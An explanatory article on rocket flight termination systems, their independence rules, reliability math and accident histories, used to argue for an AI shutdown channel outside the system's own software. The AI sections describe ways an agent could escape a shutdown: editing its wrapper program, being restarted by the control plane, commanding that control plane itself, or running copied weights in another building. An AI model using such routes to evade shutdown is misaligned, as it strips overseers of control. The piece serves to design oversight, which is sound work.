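# Rocket Flight Termination and the Case for an AI Shutdown Channel Outside the System's Own Software

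## Why can a rocket be destroyed without its own computer's help?

A flight termination system ends a rocket's flight, by explosives or by engine cut-off, without using the computer that steers the rocket. Launch ranges, the sites that host launches and protect the people around them, require one wherever a stray rocket could do serious harm on the ground. A similar proposal for artificial intelligence is that whoever runs a powerful AI system should be able to shut it down without going through the system's own software.

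If a rocket under thrust turns towards a town, the flight computer that guides and steers it should correct the turn, but that computer may be the part that has failed. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) describes a similar failure. On August 12, 1998, a Titan IV launched from Florida briefly lost power after tilting to head downrange, and its guidance system reset. The system then apparently steered as if the rocket were still on the pad and started the tilt again. Aerodynamic forces destroyed the vehicle. A command to steer properly would not have helped, because the computer was already steering correctly for the data it had.

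The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 243 failures in 5,269 orbital launches worldwide between 1975 and 2019, or about one in twenty. Orders to destroy a vehicle are a bit rarer. The National Research Council counted 22 in 604 launches, including missile tests, at the main American ranges in Florida and California from 1988 to November 1999. Often the order was superfluous because the vehicle broke up before anyone could react. None of some 4,600 launches over fifty years killed or seriously injured a site worker or a member of the public. That is a good record for range safety as a whole, including the choice of routes over open sea, but only weak evidence about the termination equipment alone.

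The range safety officer has the authority to send the order. The officer mostly watches the impact point, the place where the rocket or its debris would land if thrust stopped now. A diagram in the FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* shows radar, satellite positioning and data radioed from the rocket feeding into a display. The display shows a map, the impact point and the "destruct lines" that the point must not cross.

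The place where a rocket would land if its engines stopped, called the impact point, is more useful to watch than the rocket itself because it moves much faster. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h, climbing at speed u and moving forward at speed v, would fall for t = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g seconds after its engines stopped, where g is the acceleration of gravity. It would land v × t ahead. At a height of 30 km, with a climb of 800 metres per second and a forward speed of 1,000 metres per second, the fall lasts about 195 seconds and the impact point is about 195 km away. If the engines then push sideways for one second at 20 metres per second squared, the rocket moves only about 10 metres off its line, but the impact point shifts sideways by almost 4 km.

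A rocket can still do harm after its flight is terminated. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) assumes that some hazardous debris will land whatever the operator does, and notes that no known system vaporises all of it. The aim changes from completing the mission to ending the flight where it hurts the fewest people. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges share, requires that termination be irrevocable once begun.

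Not every launch needs this protection. The FAA bases the requirement on how many casualties to expect in areas the operator does not control if a particular failure happens and nobody intervenes. Above 0.001 expected casualties, the operator must have a plan to abort the flight, unless the vehicle has already proved reliable enough. Above 0.01, the abort equipment must also meet the strictest reliability standard. A rocket over empty ocean can therefore face a lighter requirement than the same rocket near a city.

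### The argument for independence

A rocket may need to be stopped when its controller has failed. A stop order that the controller must receive, interpret and carry out will fail in exactly those cases. The whole path, from detecting the trouble to stopping the engines, therefore has to bypass the controller.

A strictly independent channel has its own sensing, power, communication link and means of stopping, and shares no part with the system it must stop. Designs go wrong because it is easy to separate one of these and leave the others shared. A separate radio receiver is no use if it draws its power from the supply whose failure caused the emergency. Even with its own power, the receiver is no use if it can only send the flight computer a request to close the fuel valves. And an officer with a working button will not press it if the only data on the screen come from a guidance system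 that reports the wrong position for the rocket.

A rocket needs a separate termination system even though most failures have nothing to do with its flight computer. When an engine bursts or a stage fails to separate, the computer still works and could shut everything down, but in some failures the computer itself is at fault. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that one launch in twenty fails, that every failed launch needs terminating, and that the computer causes one failure in five. A stop order routed through the computer would then be needed but wouldn't work in one launch out of 100. Launch ranges ask for a separate system that works at least 999 times in 1,000. If its faults are independent of the rocket's, it would fail when needed in at most one launch out of 20,000.

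Multiplying small probabilities together is valid only if the failures are unrelated. The usual problem is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate parts at once. Suppose a cellar has two pumps to keep it dry, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together one time in ten thousand. But both pumps run on mains power, and a storm that floods the cellar can also bring down the power line, stopping both just when they are needed.

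The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008) required a termination system to operate independently of every other system on the vehicle and to keep working despite any failure elsewhere. It also required duplicate parts to be physically separated, so that damage to one would spare the other. The current Range Commanders Council standard keeps both requirements in nearly the same words but allows exceptions. The termination system may share a connection where its own job requires one, for instance to shut down an engine. It may also share a component if the range approves and the operator shows that sharing does not reduce reliability. Real systems come close to full independence but do not quite reach it, and someone has to justify each exception.

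The hardest departure to refuse concerns sensing, since the controller often has the best data. The National Research Council found that position data from a rocket's own guidance system were far cleaner than radar, and could reveal a failure during stage separation three or four seconds sooner. They could also mislead. In a test of a Minuteman III missile in March 1990, the guidance data indicated a safe flight while the real impact point was moving rapidly off the planned path. In a test of the same missile in January 1972, a human error in aligning the guidance system before launch sent it five miles wide of its target, and the guidance data apparently gave no sign of it. (Radar did not catch that one in flight either, because the early deviation was too small. An independent sensor can still miss things.)

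The council recommended accepting guidance data as one of the two tracking sources that the ranges required, with the other source as a check. It thought a guidance error was very unlikely to leave a dangerous rocket flying unnoticed on any one launch. The main tracking would have to drop out, the guidance would have to turn the rocket onto a forbidden heading, the rocket would have to survive the turn and settle into stable flight, and every other sign of trouble would have to be absent. For sensing, it seems right to interpret independence as using the controller's reports but never basing the decision to stop on them alone.

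### What counts as an AI system's own computer

The term "its own computer" is fairly clear for a rocket but much less clear for an AI system, whose parts need introducing.

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Anyone with access to the file can copy it. The weights do nothing until a program loads them into the memory of specialised chips and runs the arithmetic that turns input text into output text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. Another program reads the model's output, performs any action it calls for, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

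These programs run on servers, computers that do work for other computers over a network. Large numbers of servers sit together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and connections. Because thousands of servers are too many to manage by hand, another layer of software, the control plane, starts, stops and assigns work across them. It also commonly restarts programs that stop unexpectedly.

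If an operator types "stop" to an AI agent, the word becomes input to the model, and the agent stops only if the model's output complies. This is like asking a rocket's flight computer to shut down its own engines. The operator could instead have the program surrounding the model refuse to perform any more actions, but an agent that can edit files on its server may be able to edit that program too. The server's operating system can end the program, but the control plane will restart it elsewhere once it detects that the program is missing. Ordering the control plane to keep the program stopped prevents this, provided the agent cannot give the control plane orders itself, and some agents are given the job of managing servers. Cutting the electricity to the building doesn't depend on any of this software, but it does not stop a copy of the weights running in another building.

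"Outside the system" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies which system. A workable test is to count as inside anything the AI can read, change or crash, whether directly or through other programs that act on its behalf. A rocket's wiring fixes this boundary months before launch, but an AI agent's boundary depends largely on passwords and permissions, which an administrator can change in an afternoon.

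### Independence, human judgement and location

Discussions of flight termination tend to conflate three questions: whether the termination channel is independent of the controller, whether a person makes the decision, and whether the decision is made on the ground. This is probably because the answer to all three is yes in the traditional arrangement, where an officer at a console has a radio link to separate equipment on the rocket. In other arrangements, the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

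| Arrangement | Independent of the controller? | Does a person decide at the time? | Where does the decision happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer radios a separate termination system | Yes | Yes | Ground |
| Autonomous flight safety system | Yes | No | Rocket |
| Sea Launch angle check | No | No | Rocket |
| Stop command over a drone's ordinary control link | No | Yes | Ground |
| Pilot diverts to another landing site | No | Yes | Vehicle |

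An autonomous flight safety system is a separate unit on the rocket that uses rules loaded before launch to decide whether to terminate the flight. Slides hosted by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA, 2019) describe one such system as independent and self-contained. No officer makes the decision during the flight, but it is still made outside the flight computer. People still clear the launch, confirm that the unit holds the right rules, and investigate afterwards.

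Sea Launch, a commercial venture that flew a Ukrainian and Russian rocket, also used an automatic termination system on board. According to the National Research Council, the rocket's onboard computer compared the angles reported by the guidance sensor with stored limits for each moment of flight. A false reading from that sensor could both steer the rocket wrong and pass the safety check. The arrangement did not meet the American requirement for two independent sources of data.

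The drone is the reverse case. A person on the ground is in charge, but the stop command has no independence because it travels over the same link that flies the aircraft. The Range Commanders Council accepts this for some remotely piloted aircraft, but only as a backup to a separate termination path, which must take priority and which the ordinary link must not be able to override. The pilot in the last row comes from the FAA's guidance, which counts choosing a contingency landing site as a form of flight abort. This depends on the judgement of a person on board, and it works only while the vehicle still responds to its controls.

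With AI, too, people can easily mistake human control for independence from the system's software. If a human must approve every shutdown but the approval reaches the agent as a message, that person is in the drone operator's position, relying on the software to carry out the command. A meter that cuts power to a rack of servers when consumption passes a fixed limit needs no human at the time, and may be entirely independent of the software on those servers. Asking for "a human in the loop" is therefore different from asking for an off switch beyond the AI's reach, and a company could grant either request while refusing the other.

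## How does a ground-commanded termination system work, and what keeps it independent?

In the traditional arrangement, carrying out the officer's radioed order takes a fraction of a second, while noticing the trouble and deciding what to do take longer. The hard part of the design is making sure that a failure in the rocket does not also disable the system meant to destroy it.

The Range Commanders Council uses the term "flight safety system" for the combination of the termination system on the rocket, a way to track the rocket, and a way to receive data on its condition.

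### Limit lines and the decision to destroy

Before launch, safety analysts draw the destruct lines, also called limit lines. They must leave a margin between these lines and the coast or the edge of a town, because the impact point keeps moving while people and equipment react, and debris scatters.

Suppose the impact point is heading straight for a town at 5 km per second, a speed it can reach well into the climb, and the officer needs three seconds to see the problem and press the switch. The impact point moves 15 km in that time. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the start of the command and termination, according to the Range Commanders Council, and this adds another 1.25 km. If debris may land up to 10 km from the calculated point, the line has to be at least 26.25 km short of the town. A one-second delay in getting tracking data to the screen would move the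 line back another 5 km.

Analysts can't make up for delays just by drawing every destruct line closer to the planned path, because a healthy rocket strays a little and the officer would end up destroying good rockets. Slow equipment also limits the operator when nothing goes wrong. The council notes that longer delays can rule out some trajectories or restrict launches to calmer weather, and can also prevent an errant rocket from flying on to a lesser but still useful mission.

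The officer follows rules that the range and the launch operator agree on before the flight. Typically the officer must terminate if the impact point crosses a line, if the rocket is plainly out of control, or if tracking is lost for too long. The limit on lost tracking is the shortest time in which the impact point could reach a line. If the last good reading put the impact point 50 km from a line, and the rocket's worst possible turn would move it towards the line at 5 km per second, it could arrive in ten seconds. If no data return by then, the officer has to send the order without knowing whether anything is wrong. The people who write the rules make most of the decisions in advance because three seconds is too little time for the officer to weigh the loss of a satellite against the danger to a town.

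Range personnel, not the company launching the rocket, physically operate the termination console, and the company may not activate the system without their approval. The council also requires that no single fault in the ground equipment deprive the officer of a safety-critical reading. Combining several measurements into one indicator needs specific approval, presumably because the combined indicator can hide a problem in one of them. Each electronic display must show that new data are still arriving, because a frozen screen looks much like a steady flight.

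### From the switch to the explosives

A section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) that the FAA has since retired included in the ground half of the path the activation switches, the transmitters and their antennas, all the links and software in between, any auxiliary stations, and support equipment such as power and air conditioning. An overheated transmitter room can block a command just as a cut cable can. The regulations also gave arm and destruct commands priority over anything else on the transmitter, and required the operator to record the flight data and every voice channel during the countdown and flight.

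American ranges commonly send termination commands at 421, 425 or 428 megahertz. In the standard version, the radio signal carries combinations of fixed tones. Tones A and C together mean "arm", and tones A and B mean "terminate", but the receiver acts on a terminate command only if an arm command came first. Random noise could therefore destroy a rocket only by matching both combinations in the right order. The tones give much less protection against someone who knows the sequence and has a strong transmitter. Newer receivers can take digital messages instead, and the standard includes tests for equipment that checks messages cryptographically.

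The signal has to reach a rocket that may be tumbling, so the Range Commanders Council requires it to exceed the minimum for reliable reception by at least 12 decibels (about sixteen times the power) over 95% of all directions around the vehicle. Exhaust can also weaken the signal. For a solid-fuel motor, engineers must assume that the plume cuts it at least a hundredfold when the path to the transmitter lies within 20 degrees of the tail.

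The radio equipment sits on or above the last stage that could reach a populated area. A standard receiver must produce its output between 4 and 25 milliseconds after a complete command arrives. That output should go directly to the arming device.

The arming device, or safe-and-arm device, keeps the explosives from firing while technicians work around them. It may use a mechanical barrier or some other positive break in the firing circuit. On an ordinary launch, the termination system must be ready before the crew arms the circuits that ignite the engines. Otherwise, a rocket could leave the pad without a working termination system. On the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, ground commands armed the device about five minutes before ignition, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*.

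The explosives serve different purposes in solid-fuel and liquid-fuel rockets. Nobody can switch off a solid-fuel motor once it is burning, but it needs high internal pressure to produce useful thrust. A shaped charge, which concentrates its blast along a line, cuts the casing open and releases the pressure. The council forbids the termination from detonating the propellant. With a liquid-fuel rocket, the officer must be able to shut down the engines first and then break open the tanks to disperse the fuel. Some liquid-fuel rockets need only the shutdown, if the range accepts the risk of an intact vehicle hitting the ground. If people are on board, the ground equipment can insert a delay between shutdown and destruction so that the crew can escape.

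According to NASA's parts list, the termination system on each Shuttle booster had two antennas, two receivers and two detonators, but only one safe-and-arm device and one shaped charge. It had two batteries, and judging by its name, one of them also powered the equipment for recovering the booster from the sea. Under the current standard, sharing a battery like that would need the range's specific approval.

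### When the rocket loses power or guidance

A ground-commanded termination system can still work if the rocket's main electrical supply fails and the flight computer shuts down in the middle of a turn. The termination receivers run on their own batteries, pick up the command through their own antennas, decode it and send it straight to the arming devices. The flight computer has no part in any of these steps. A brief fault like the power loss on the Titan IV of August 1998 could therefore disrupt the guidance system without affecting the termination path.

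The council's electrical rules prohibit fuses that could disable the termination circuits under the abnormal conditions of a failing flight. A fuse protects equipment by disconnecting it, but a termination system has to work only once and is destroyed when it does. A component that fails its self-test must report the failure and keep running. Components must also hold their last state through a power dropout of up to 50 milliseconds, so that an armed system stays armed.

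If the rocket breaks up, a lower stage may keep flying, cut off from the receivers further up. Any such stage that could reach a protected area needs an automatic device that senses the separation and fires the charges, using electrical power from the same stage. Engineers must also show that the device will act before the breakup disables it.

The termination system can also lose its own power or radio link, and some designs treat that loss as a reason to terminate. In one type of receiver covered by the standard, the safeguard triggers when the supply voltage stays too low for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Losing the radio link for longer than a set time can have the same effect. With two receivers, engineers can connect them so that each one, while working, blocks the other from acting on such a loss. If one battery dies, the rocket then keeps flying, because the officer can still destroy it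 through the second receiver. The rocket destroys itself only when both receivers have lost power or contact.

This can destroy a working rocket. The council allows it if the operator accepts the risk to the mission, works out how likely such events are, and shows that they would not put people in danger. More generally, the standard is stricter about failed terminations, which put the public at risk, than about unwanted ones, which mostly harm the people who chose to fly. No single fault may prevent a termination, but a single fault may cause an unwanted one if it creates no unacceptable danger and the operator formally accepts the possible loss.

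### How the standard keeps the parts separate

The current edition of the council's standard, RCC 319-25, dates from June 2025. Its basic method is to use two complete paths, or "strings", from receiver to explosives, and to check for anything that could disable both. It allows more exceptions than the word "independent" might suggest.

| What both strings might share | What the standard requires | What the range may allow |
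|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries independent of the rocket, with a dedicated source for each string | Shared rocket batteries, if loss of power triggers termination |
| Location | Maximum separation, for example on opposite sides of the rocket | Less separation on small vehicles |
| Wiring | Separate cables and connectors | Connections to other systems where termination requires them |
| Antennas | Isolation, so that a short circuit in one receiver's path does not block the other | One antenna or signal coupler for both strings |
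| Explosive charge | Redundant means of setting it off | One charge, with a separate source firing each end |
| Engine valves | Electrically isolated control circuits | The same valves that the engine normally uses |

The exception for antennas covers only passive parts, which need no power and have little in them that can fail. Sharing a valve is riskier, because a jammed valve can prevent both the flight computer and the termination system from shutting down the engine. The standard therefore requires at least two valves where shutdown is the main means of termination, each able to stop the engine alone.

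The ground crew also needs to know the termination system's battery voltages, its signal strength and whether it is armed. These readings travel down through the rocket's ordinary data link, and a fault on the rocket could come back along the wire that carries them. A termination component must therefore work normally even if one of its monitoring outputs is short-circuited for five minutes. If the data link fails, the officer has less information but can still send the order to terminate.

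Engineers also have to check for less obvious connections between the strings, such as unintended electrical paths that could cause or block a termination even when every component works. They examine each connector to show that no single bent pin could do either. On a multistage rocket, the explosion on one stage could cut the lines to another before that stage's charges have received the order. The council calls this "fratricide", and engineers check that it will not happen.

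Tracking has its own standard, so RCC 319-25 covers it mainly for cases where an autonomous unit makes the termination decision. Such a unit needs at least two adequate and independent tracking sources. If one is a navigation system that the rocket also uses for guidance, it counts only if it is checked against an independent source after every critical event in the flight. The two-source rule that the National Research Council described for ground-commanded launches has the same purpose, which is that at least one tracking source should not depend on the system that may be steering the rocket wrong.

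Each operator negotiates a version of the standard for its own rocket, line by line, with the safety offices of the ranges it will use. It may propose a different design if it can show an equivalent level of safety. Anything that significantly increases the risk needs a waiver, which another range can refuse to accept. Ranges outside the United States also use the standard. SSC, the Swedish company that runs the Esrange launch site, follows it with minor changes, according to its *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

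### The American rules in late 2026

Part 417 of the federal commercial launch regulations contained detailed rules for termination equipment, including the appendix on independence and physical separation. According to the FAA's *Legacy Regulations*, Parts 415, 417, 431 and 435 left the federal code on March 10, 2026, and every licence under them had expired by March 9. Part 417 is still a good description of how engineers build these systems.

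The FAA (2026) announced on March 17 that Part 450 now covers all commercial launch and reentry licences. The agency describes the rule as performance-based, meaning that it sets the safety result and gives the operator more freedom over how to reach it. Much of the detail about batteries, connectors and receivers therefore comes from RCC 319 rather than the regulation. A range can also impose its own requirements on launches from its site, whatever the licence permits.

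Part 450 has two classes of abort equipment. If expected casualties exceed 0.01, the operator needs the stricter class, a "highly reliable flight safety system". Between 0.001 and 0.01, the operator may use a less reliable system. That system still has to meet the general rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* that no credible fault may increase the risk to the public beyond that of normal operation.

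FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) describes one acceptable way for termination equipment to meet that rule. The first version applies only to single-use systems and does not cover tracking or the software in automated units. A company that plans to reuse the equipment, or to rely on software for the termination decision, has to do more of the work of showing compliance itself.

The FAA has proposed changes to the flight-abort requirements and plans a broader overhaul of licensing for 2027, Ryan reported on November 5 in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026). The proposals would change how operators show that they have protected people against accidents with multiple casualties, and they are open for comment until December 9, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). As of December 5, the existing Part 450 requirements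 still apply.

### What 0.999 at 95% confidence means

The Range Commanders Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. The first number is the proportion of occasions on which the system would work. The second concerns the evidence. Roughly, the operator needs results good enough that a system with a reliability of 0.999 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. (It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough, although people often read it that way.)

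An operator who wanted to show this by testing alone would need a very large number of trials. If a system works with probability 0.999 each time, and the trials are independent, it will pass n trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. To bring that probability down to 5%, we need

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The operator needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A less reliable system would be even less likely to pass them all. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

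Running 2,995 trials at one a day would take more than eight years, and each full trial would use up a set of explosives. Real flights don't provide enough data either. Even if the equipment had worked perfectly for all 22 destruct orders in the National Research Council's count, the same calculation would give a reliability of only about 87% at 95% confidence.

The standard avoids this problem by treating the reliability requirement as met if the operator complies with the rest of the document, which means following the design rules, testing the components, and checking the whole system before flight. The case for reliability then rests on using parts that can survive much worse conditions than they should ever meet, having two of most parts, and finding damage before launch, rather than on a long run of successes.

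For a single-flight component, testers shake sample units at twice the level used in acceptance tests, for at least three times as long. They also apply three shocks in each direction along each of three axes, each at least twice as strong as the worst expected in flight. Electronic components go through 24 temperature cycles between −34 °C or colder and 71 °C or hotter. Units intended for flight then undergo the gentler acceptance tests, which are meant to catch manufacturing defects. Because an explosive can be fired only once, testers fire a sample from each batch and use the results to accept or reject the rest.

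All of this depends on knowing how rough the flight will be. Engineers can't be sure of that for a new rocket, so until they have measurements from three flights, they add 11 °C to the predicted temperature extremes and increase the predicted vibration by about 60% and the predicted shock by about 70%.

The checks become more frequent as launch approaches. Receivers must be tested within 180 days of flight, and the installed antenna system within 90 days. Within three days of flight, the crew tests each string from end to end on its flight batteries, with simulators in place of the explosive initiators. The crew may have to repeat this test if a cable is disconnected afterwards or lightning strikes. In the last hour before launch, the range's transmitter sends a live signal to the receivers while the explosives remain safe. If anything unexpected happens to the termination equipment in flight,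 approval for later flights lapses until the range accepts an explanation and a remedy.

Engineers also calculate a predicted reliability. Under the old Part 417, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a statistically valid model that accounted for single faults and unintended circuits. Under RCC 319-25, the calculation is similar and uses handbook failure rates for electronic parts over at least 150% of the expected flight time. If a string has a predicted rate of 100 failures per million hours and the flight lasts ten minutes, the chance of failure over 15 minutes is 1 in 40,000, far better than the target.

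Most of the risk probably comes from problems that a table of part failure rates mostly misses, such as a connector that a technician fitted badly or a shock that the designers underestimated. The council requires a separate analysis of single failures that includes procedural and human errors. Still, 0.999 is better understood as a demanding engineering standard than as an observed frequency.

The old Part 417 set the same target separately for the ground half of the path and the half on the rocket. An order needs both halves, so if each works 999 times in 1,000, the complete path works about 998 times. If one launch in twenty needs terminating, as assumed earlier, the equipment would fail to deliver a necessary order in about one launch in 10,000, rather than one in 20,000. These figures cover only equipment, and exclude the chance that the tracking data mislead the officer or that the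 officer decides too late.

### What a shared fault does to the arithmetic

Suppose each of two strings fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in 10,000, so the pair's reliability is 0.9999, well above the target.

Now suppose that one tenth of each string's failures come from causes that disable both strings, such as a fire or a design error. These shared causes have a probability of 0.001. Each string fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.009, and both do so together with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is

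0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

or about 11 times in 10,000. The pair has become eleven times more likely to fail, although neither string is any worse than before. At 0.9989, it now misses the target.

Adding a third string barely helps. The chance that all three fail separately is less than one in a million, but shared causes still disable all three ten times in 10,000, so the system still just misses the target. Reducing shared causes from a tenth of failures to a hundredth helps far more. Shared causes then disable the original pair once in 10,000 times, and separate failures disable it about once more, so the pair fails about twice in 10,000.

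The arithmetic explains why so much of the standard concerns where engineers put the batteries and which way they mount the boxes. But nobody can measure the shared fraction very well, because good systems rarely have the failures that would reveal it. The figure of a tenth is an assumption for the example. Engineers have to look for shared causes one by one, and they may miss some.

Placing the two strings apart on the rocket doesn't protect against faults they both had when they left the factory. Two receivers from the same production line can have the same bad joint or software error. The council addresses such faults mostly through manufacturing rules. Makers must follow documented processes, and a component must repeat its qualification tests if its maker moves the factory or stops production for more than three years. If one non-rechargeable lithium battery fails its acceptance test,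 the whole production lot is rejected. Safety-critical software must be independently checked, and no single software failure may disable both strings.

On a ground-commanded flight, both strings also depend on a command from the same officer, who relies on a single estimate of where the rocket is going. If that estimate is wrong or the command comes too late, a second receiver does not help.

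## What happened in flights where termination was needed or went wrong?

Accident investigations give some idea of where termination arrangements fail. The receivers and explosives that the standards cover in detail caused a problem in only one of the seven flights below. Most of the other problems came from guidance systems, ground equipment or the people in charge.

| Flight | What failed | What happened |
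|---|---|---|
| Challenger's boosters, January 1986 | The Shuttle itself, then the prediction of how loose boosters would fly | An officer destroyed both boosters by radio |
| Pegasus, February 1993 | Communication and authority on the ground | The rocket launched despite an abort call |
| Ariane 501, June 1996 | Both guidance units, through one software error | The rocket broke up and its automatic destruct system fired |
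| Electron, May 2017 | Ground equipment that processed flight data | Officials terminated a healthy rocket |
| Ariane VA241, January 2018 | A wrong setting in both guidance units | The rocket flew 20 degrees off course and nobody terminated it |
| Starship, April 2023 | Control of the engines, then the explosives' effect | The rocket broke up well after the termination command |
| Starship flight 7, January 2025 | Propulsion, after a fire | The upper stage broke up and debris fell over a wide area |

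### Guidance units that fail together

Ariane 501, the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, had two guidance units with identical hardware and software. Each measured the rocket's motion and calculated its speed and angles. One sent its data to the flight computer while the other ran as a backup.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a calculation in which each unit converted a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal speed, and it became too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, the rocket for which engineers had written the software. This caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The calculation served no purpose after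 lift-off, but engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight because on Ariane 4 this made it quicker to restart an interrupted countdown.

Both units stopped about 36.7 seconds into the launch sequence. The spare stopped first, one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit, so the flight computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the flight computer used as if they were measurements, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees out of line with the oncoming air, and at about 39 seconds it began to break up. The boosters tore loose, breaking their links to the main stage, which triggered the destruct system. The debris fell over about 12 square kilometres, nearly all of it mangrove swamp or savanna.

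A third identical unit would presumably have stopped as well. The destruct system worked because it responded to a physical break in the rocket and did not need guidance data. It also needed no order from the ground, which was fortunate because the rocket broke up little more than two seconds after guidance failed. But since the rocket was already disintegrating, the flight is better evidence that the destruct system survived the guidance fault than that it could have stopped a rocket flying steadily towards a town.

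Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and identified seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three alone, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody then tested a unit against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and Lions concluded that such a test would have exposed the problem. The inquiry blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down one unit and using the other makes sense when the first has a broken component, but if both are running the same faulty software, the shutdown rule disables two units with working hardware.

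More than twenty years later, on flight VA241, both guidance units of another Ariane 5 had the same wrong setting. The mission required an unusual alignment of 70 degrees, but both units were set to the usual 90, according to the European Space Agency's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018). The rocket headed 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds of flight, which would put it about 35 km from its intended position after 100 km of travel. Comparing the two units would not have revealed the error because they agreed. The usual simulator test before launch did not reveal it either because a few of the mission's settings were left unchecked.

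Nobody sent a destruct command when an Ariane 5 launched from French Guiana flew off course. The French space agency, CNES, monitors launches from the site, and two people follow the rocket's position on separate radars. Its stated rule is to destroy a dangerously deviating rocket before it can leave its flight corridor. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) notes that the launch display initially showed the rocket veering south, and that people living nearby were worried that it had passed close to the town of Kourou with no attempt to destroy it. Later, tracking stations in Brazil and on Ascension Island were pointing the wrong way. Arianespace (2018), the company that sold the launch, reported that data was lost 9 minutes and 26 seconds after liftoff. The two satellites still reached orbit, but the orbit was tilted at 20 degrees to the equator instead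 of 3.

The Assemblée nationale's *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane* records a political dispute over the danger to Kourou. Bastien Lachaud, a member of the French parliament, said the rocket had flown over the town. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, denied this but accepted that it had come closer than on earlier launches. She argued that the rocket had never endangered anyone because it was working perfectly and only a setting was wrong.

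This isn't very reassuring, because a rocket that works perfectly on the wrong heading can still suffer an engine failure, and its debris would then fall somewhere the planners had not intended. People watching the flight also couldn't have known that the wrong setting was the only problem. But destroying the rocket near the coast would have been risky too, and leaving it alone may have been correct if its impact point never reached a limit line. VA241 was clearly a guidance failure but only possibly a termination failure, since the inquiry's published conclusions cover how the wrong setting got into the guidance units and do not settle whether the safety officers should have acted.

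### What the officers could see

When the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on January 28, 1986, its two solid-fuel boosters came out of the fireball still burning. In a statement quoted by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Major Gerald Bieringer, the range safety officer, recalled that his two sources for the impact point diverged about 76 seconds after launch and then jumped around wildly. He was about to recommend doing nothing, since the whole vehicle seemed to have exploded, when he saw on a video screen that one booster had steadied and was flying towards the upper left corner of the picture. He thought it might endanger land or ships, so he sent the "arm" command, waited about ten seconds, and sent "fire" about 110 seconds after launch.

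The separate system worked. Although the Shuttle had disintegrated, the boosters' own receivers and charges could still carry out an order. But the order came about 34 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and the commission concluded that the officer would not have sent it without live television pictures. Earlier studies had predicted that boosters released too soon would tumble, making their landing point predictable, and the range had based its safety rules on that prediction. Instead, the boosters flew on under power without tumbling.

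The formal criteria also fitted the situation badly. They called for destruction if the vehicle crossed the limits set before launch and the flight director in Houston judged that it was no longer under control. Bieringer had no usable impact point to compare with the limits and had to judge from a camera picture. This can be read as an argument for letting a person decide, since rules that relied on the impact-point display alone could have left the boosters flying. It is also an argument for more kinds of sensor, because the camera was useful precisely in that it did not depend on the tracking data or on anyone's prediction of how a booster would move.

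The Shuttle's charges had been controversial for years. The first four flights had ejection seats, and planners wanted to be able to destroy the Shuttle if the crew ejected and left it flying uncontrolled. NASA later disabled the seats but kept the charges, although the crew could no longer escape. The accident convinced the commission that the boosters needed some kind of range safety equipment, but the commission asked NASA and the Air Force to reconsider the charges on the external fuel tank. Investigators had recovered the tank's charges intact, which ruled them out as a cause of the accident.

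Two other ground-commanded terminations were more straightforward, because the rocket was visibly in trouble and an officer had little reason to doubt the order. FlightGlobal's *Hyper-X lost in Pegasus failure* describes how a Pegasus booster carrying NASA's X-43A research aircraft began to shed pieces about eight seconds into its flight in June 2001 and went out of control. Officials destroyed it 51 seconds after its release from a carrier aircraft, and Spaceflight Now reported that the debris fell harmlessly into the Pacific. In August 2008, an experimental rocket veered off course after leaving Wallops Island in Virginia. Officials destroyed it 27 seconds into the flight, about 3.5 km up, according to SatNews' *NASA Disappointed Destroys Rocket After Launch* (2008). There were no reports of injuries or damage.

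### A healthy rocket terminated

The first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, on May 25, 2017, ended in a false termination. About four minutes after launch from New Zealand, when the rocket was 224 km up, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. Range safety officials followed their standard procedure and terminated the flight. In a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis*, the company blamed a "data loss time out" caused by a contractor's misconfigured equipment. That equipment turned radio signals into the data that safety officials used to monitor the rocket, according to Associated Press' *Rocket Lab says ground equipment marred* (2017).

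Electron's termination system shuts down the engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Nothing suggests that the system malfunctioned. The flight computer was steering correctly and the officials followed their rule, but they could not tell whether the rocket had stopped sending good data or a ground station had stopped processing it.

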